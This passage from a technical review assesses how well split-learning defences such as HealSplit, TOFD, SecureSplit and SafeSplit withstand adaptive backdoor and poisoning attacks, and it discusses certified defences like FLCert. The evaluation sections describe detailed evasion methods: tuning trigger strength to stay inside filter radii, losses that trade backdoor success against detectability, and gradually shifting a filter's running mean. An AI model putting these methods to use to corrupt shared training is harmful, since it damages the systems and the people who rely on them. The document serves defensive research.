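Existing attacks can't show how well a defence withstands an attacker who knows it, because they weren't designed to evade it. Shui and colleagues criticise earlier defences as too weak against adaptive attacks, but the main text of their paper tests ProtoGuard-SL against only three existing attacks. When its filter discarded about 30% of each class instead of the default half, the VILLAIN backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 6% to 68%.

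A likely reason is the amount of poison in the target class. VILLAIN alters only examples of that class, which is one of ten, so if the 5% poisoning rate refers to all embeddings, half of that class was poisoned. Discarding 30% of the class would then leave much of the poison in place, while discarding half could remove all of it. An attacker who knew this could poison 6% of all embeddings instead, so that poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in the target class. The class median, which the filter treats as normal, could then shift towards the poisoned examples.

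### What the published tests tried

Xie and Lyu tested HealSplit against an attacker who makes the anomaly scores of poisoned smashed data match those of clean data as closely as possible. Poisoned data that passes the graph check then enters the training data for the generator and the student network. HealSplit's accuracy fell noticeably, but it remained more accurate than the strongest existing defences on several datasets. The paper gives these accuracies only in a chart.

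In the test of TOFD by Xie and colleagues, a hostile client kept the shift it caused in a class's pooled data within the margin perturbation, the amount of variation TOFD allows honest clients. Some of the poison got through, and its effect built up as the servers merged the models. TOFD still beat the strongest alternatives on five datasets, but the text again gives no accuracies, so an operator can't tell from it how much accuracy fell.

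The attack also exploits the way TOFD's stages depend on one another. A client that passes the margin check gets its samples past the sample filter, and the guidance model learns nothing from those samples because it trains only on rejected ones. HealSplit has a similar weakness, because its later networks learn from data that the graph has already labelled as clean or poisoned.

Dou and colleagues give actual figures for SecureSplit. Their attacker has full knowledge of the system and adjusts the trigger's strength $\lambda$ by binary search. The attacker tries the midpoint of a range, moves up if the poisoned embedding falls inside the filter's radius and down if it doesn't, and repeats until the range is very small. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

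| Defence | 1 of 4 clients hostile | 3 of 8 clients hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 97% |
| Multi-Krum | 55% | 89% |
| VFLIP | 15% | 39% |
| SecureSplit | 8% | 14% |

With one hostile client, the adaptive attack did barely better than VILLAIN, which succeeded 6% of the time. That difference could be noise, since the adaptive attack's success rate varied between 3% and 8% when Dou and colleagues changed the round in which poisoning began. With three hostile clients, the adaptive attack succeeded 14% of the time and VILLAIN 4%, a difference less likely to be noise.

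The low rates are also puzzling. The search keeps only triggers that pass the filter, so the poison should stay in the training data, much as it would without a defence. The search may have had to weaken the trigger until it hardly worked. Alternatively, the poison may have passed the filter in the attacker's calculation but not on the server, because UMAP, the compression step, can arrange the points differently each time the data changes. In that case, the attack was badly aimed, and we can infer little from the 8% rate about how a better-aimed attack would perform. Dou and colleagues could settle this by reporting the final trigger strength and the share of poisoned embeddings that the filter accepted.

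The binary search can also miss stronger triggers. When one strength fails, the search rules out every greater strength, but after UMAP a stronger trigger may still pass. Suppose strengths of 1 and 3 pass but 2 fails. A search between 0 and 4 tries 2 first, moves down, and never tries 3.

A better attack would change the trigger's pattern as well as its strength. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes PPoison, which adds a trainable layer to alter the smashed data and tunes that layer on the attacker's own copy of a classifier. An attacker could tune such a layer against a copy of the filter at the same time.

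Rieger and colleagues ran the widest range of adaptive tests, on SafeSplit. In some of them the attacker knows the server's current layers, which is more than their threat model allows. The hostile client trains with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the error on its own data, including the backdoor examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how suspicious the model looks. A smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on escaping detection. When $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measured rotation away from the starting model, the attack success rates were:

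| $\alpha$ | No defence | SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 0.0% |

The same backdoor succeeded 59.3% of the time without the extra term, so the disguise barely reduced its success even at $\alpha = 0.25$. This suggests the attacker could have given the term much more weight. The starting model is also a poor one to imitate, because an honest client's turn changes the weights, and a turn that hardly changes them could stand out too. To make the setting more realistic, Rieger and colleagues repeated the test with a different reference, a server model trained separately from the same starting point, and SafeSplit still stopped the attack.

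The malicious client tried a wider range of $\alpha$ against the frequency check. SafeSplit detected the attack when $\alpha$ was near 1, and the client failed to plant a backdoor when $\alpha$ was near 0. Values in between produced scrambled weights, which SafeSplit also detected. The attack success rate stayed at 0% when the client tried to lower both scores at once, and when it tried to keep all the weights close to a reference model.

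This is the best evidence from adaptive attacks for any of the four defences, because one of the attacks targets both of SafeSplit's checks. But the standard set-up has only two hostile clients out of ten, and SafeSplit claims to tolerate four. Four clients could make their updates resemble one another, so that each looks less unusual. Attacks can also succeed more often than a defence's designers report. Dou and colleagues measured success rates of 15 to 32% against SafeSplit with an attack that was not adapted to it, although a misprinted formula may have affected their version of the defence.

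### Tolerance for honest variation is also tolerance for poison

All these defences have to accept some variation, because honest clients differ. An attacker who knows how much variation a filter accepts can send poisoned data that falls just inside the limit. If the filter uses accepted data to update what counts as normal, the poisoned data also moves the limit.

A simplified model shows how far this can go. Suppose the smashed data for one class is a single number and honest data stays centred at 0. The server accepts anything within 1.9 of its running mean $m$, close to the limit in the earlier example of TOFD's first check. Each round, the new mean is 80% old mean and 20% newly accepted data. Poison makes up 20% of the accepted data, and the attacker always places it at $m + 1.9$. Then

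$$m_{t+1} = 0.8\,m_t + 0.2\,\bigl[0.8 \times 0 + 0.2\,(m_t + 1.9)\bigr] = 0.84\,m_t + 0.076$$

Starting from 0, the mean reaches 0.076 after one round, 0.28 after five and 0.39 after ten. It settles at $0.076/0.16 = 0.475$, where the honest data and the poison shift it by equal and opposite amounts. The server then accepts poison up to 2.375 from the true centre. The bias is bounded but lasts as long as the attack does, and no sample ever exceeds the limit.

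Kloft and Laskov proved the general result for a filter that averages its data in this way. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the data and the filter's radius is $r$, the expected shift never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

The weight given to new data affects how quickly the mean moves but not where it stops. With a radius of 1.9, the final shifts are:

| Poison in accepted data | Final shift of the mean |
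|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.475 |
| 40% | 1.27 |

An operator can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how much of the accepted data an attacker would need to supply. If data 3.0 from the true centre would do real harm, the attacker has to move the mean by 1.1 before the server accepts such data, which takes about 37% of the accepted data.

The limit disappears if an attacker supplies all the data for a class, which could happen in a round where no honest client has any. The mean then moves by $0.2 \times 1.9 = 0.38$ every round, so after ten such rounds it is 3.8 from the true centre, twice the radius. This is another reason to require a minimum number of clients per class before updating the reference.

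A moving mean can also cause the filter to reject honest data, which weakens the pull back towards the centre. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by restoring a safe earlier state and pausing updates if the false alarm rate exceeds a limit $a$. The bound then becomes

$$\frac{\nu + a(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-a)}\,r$$

With 20% poison and a 5% limit on false alarms, the largest expected shift rises from 0.475 to 0.60. The server needs known honest samples to measure false alarms, so a few trusted clients would help here too.

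More varied honest data makes the problem worse because it widens the limit. In the earlier TOFD example, doubling the median absolute deviation from 0.15 to 0.30 would raise the limit from 1.92 to 2.58 and the final shift from 0.48 to 0.65. Dou and colleagues' results also suggest that a wider limit helps the attacker. When SecureSplit used its original radius instead of the enlarged one, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 8% to 4%, but accuracy also fell from 87% to 82%.

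One response is to make honest clients more alike in the part of the model they share. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) lets each client keep its own final layers while all clients learn a common representation of the data. Its guarantee avoids the bias that differences between clients' data and models cause in ordinary robust merging. The remaining error depends on how accurately the clients have learned the representation, how many samples they have, and how noisy their gradients are. This approach could suit a U-shaped system in which each device keeps its own last layers and does not merge them with others'. But the guarantee covers only how gradients are merged, so a server would still need to screen smashed data.

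Using a median is a simpler improvement. Suppose the honest data in the example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.63, so 1.9 is about three standard deviations. With 20% poison on one side, the median of the accepted data would be about 0.20 instead of 0.475. Widening the limit would barely change the median, because moving the poison farther out doesn't change how many points lie on each side. However, the accepted poison would still enter the training data.

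The model leaves out the effect of poison on honest clients. In split learning, poison affects the gradients that honest clients receive and so changes their client models. Honest data may therefore not stay centred at 0, and the true shift could exceed the bound.

The evidence is mixed on how much a shift can harm the model and still pass a defence. The tests of SafeSplit suggest that a backdoor sometimes needs larger changes than honest clients make. However, the optimised weight attack on DnC left the model at 7.3% accuracy on real handwriting while staying within what DnC would accept.

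### Attacking every stage at once

HealSplit, TOFD, SecureSplit and SafeSplit each report adaptive tests written by their own designers, who know the weak points better than anyone but have little reason to keep searching once an attack fails. Except in Rieger and colleagues' tests of SafeSplit, each attack targeted only one component of the defence. None of the tests combined poisoned smashed data with weights altered after the last batch.

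A stronger test would include every check in one optimisation. The attacker would look for the poison $z$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}}(z) + \sum_i \lambda_i \max\bigl(0,\, s_i(z) - \tau_i\bigr)$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is lower when the poison does more damage, $s_i$ is the poison's score on check $i$, $\tau_i$ is the highest score that passes, and $\lambda_i$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Against TOFD, the checks would be the client's distance from the class reference, the margin perturbation and the sample threshold. Against HealSplit, they would include the graph score and the student's judgement. The attacker would tune the uploaded weights separately to pass the federation server's aggregation rule.

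The researchers should then report how much poison passed each check and how far accuracy fell. If nearly all of it passed and accuracy hardly changed, that is good evidence for the defence, because it limits attackers to harmless poison. If accuracy collapsed, the later stages add little once the attacker knows about them. If the checks blocked the poison, the optimisation may have been too weak. Switching off the checks one at a time would help to find out, because an effective attack should get past a single remaining check fairly easily. The researchers should also repeat the optimisation from several starting points and increase the effort until the damage stops growing.

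As of December 2026, no independent researchers appear to have published an attack on HealSplit, TOFD or SafeSplit, but independent work on ordinary federated learning suggests what to expect. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attack in which a hostile client learns from indirect signs of how the server handled earlier updates, and uses this feedback to adjust the balance between doing damage and looking normal. This made the poison both more effective and harder to detect under robust merging rules.

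An attacker could get more of this feedback in split learning, because a client uploads its weights once per merger but may exchange dozens of batches in between. If the server returns no gradient for samples it rejects, the attacker learns almost immediately which ones failed. Returning a gradient for every sample would hide the rejections, as long as the rejected samples didn't update the server model.

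Privacy measures don't prevent adaptive attacks. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tests attacks on systems in which clients add noise to protect their data. The attacker trains in reverse to maximise the model's error while staying within the limits of the privacy method and the merging rule. Across three privacy methods, three datasets and two networks, the attacks either kept training from converging or significantly lowered accuracy. *XFED* describes an attack on robust merging rules that doesn't require hostile clients to coordinate.

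### Guarantees against any attack

Certified defences don't need to guess what the attacker will do next, because they come with a proof that a limited number of hostile clients can't change a prediction. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each group, and has the models vote on every prediction.

In the simpler version, each client belongs to one group, which the server assigns by hashing the client's user ID. One hostile client can therefore corrupt only one model. At worst it takes a vote from the leading label and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leading label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then $m$ hostile clients can't change the result as long as

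$$2m < n_1 - n_2$$

Suppose 11 models classify a photograph, with nine voting for "cat" and two for "dog". Three hostile clients can change at most three votes, which still leaves "cat" ahead six to five, so the prediction is safe whatever they send. The guarantee also covers backdoors, because a picture with a trigger is just another input. It applies to each prediction separately, so a picture on which the models disagree may have little protection or none.

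With 1,000 clients, 100 of them hostile, FLCert achieved a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST, meaning that no attack by those 100 clients can push accuracy below 81%. This required 500 models, each trained by two clients on average. If the clients shared MNIST's 60,000 training images equally, a typical model learned from about 120 images. Having so few images per model is probably the main reason the certified accuracy is so far below the roughly 97% that a single model reaches without an attack.

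A second version draws groups at random, and a client can belong to several. With ten hospitals in groups of three, there are 120 possible groups, and each hospital would belong to 36 of them. When there are too many groups to train them all, the server trains only a sample of them, and the guarantee then has a small chance of being wrong.

Cao and colleagues also criticise CRFL, an earlier certified defence against backdoors in federated learning. CRFL assumes that the hostile clients train on triggered data, enlarge their updates and send them all in the same round. It also assumes a limit on how much they change their training data. A real attacker can violate both assumptions, and Cao and colleagues argue that a single client could then defeat the defence. Their criticism is a rival's, but it follows directly from CRFL's assumptions.

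Neither guarantee was designed for smashed data, and no published certificate appears to cover it. FLCert's reasoning should apply if each group trains its own client and server models. A hostile client could then falsify inputs, labels, smashed data and weights, but would affect only one vote. The groups could not share anything updated from client submissions, including class references, generators and trust scores. A single server model for all groups would invalidate the guarantee, because poisoned smashed data from one client could influence every vote.

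Each prediction would take much more computation and communication than in ordinary federated learning, because a device would have to run every group's client model and send smashed data to each matching server model. In the earlier traffic example, one image produces 32.8 kB of smashed data per group, so ten groups would need 328 kB per prediction and 500 groups would need 16.4 MB, which would take nearly seven seconds to send on a 20-megabit link.

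Small systems can't form many groups, though. Twenty devices in five groups of four would be safe against at most two hostile devices, and only when all five models make the same prediction. Ten groups of two would be safe against up to four if all ten models agreed, but each model would be trained on data from only two devices. If each device held just two of ten classes, each model would be trained on at most four classes, and the models would often disagree.
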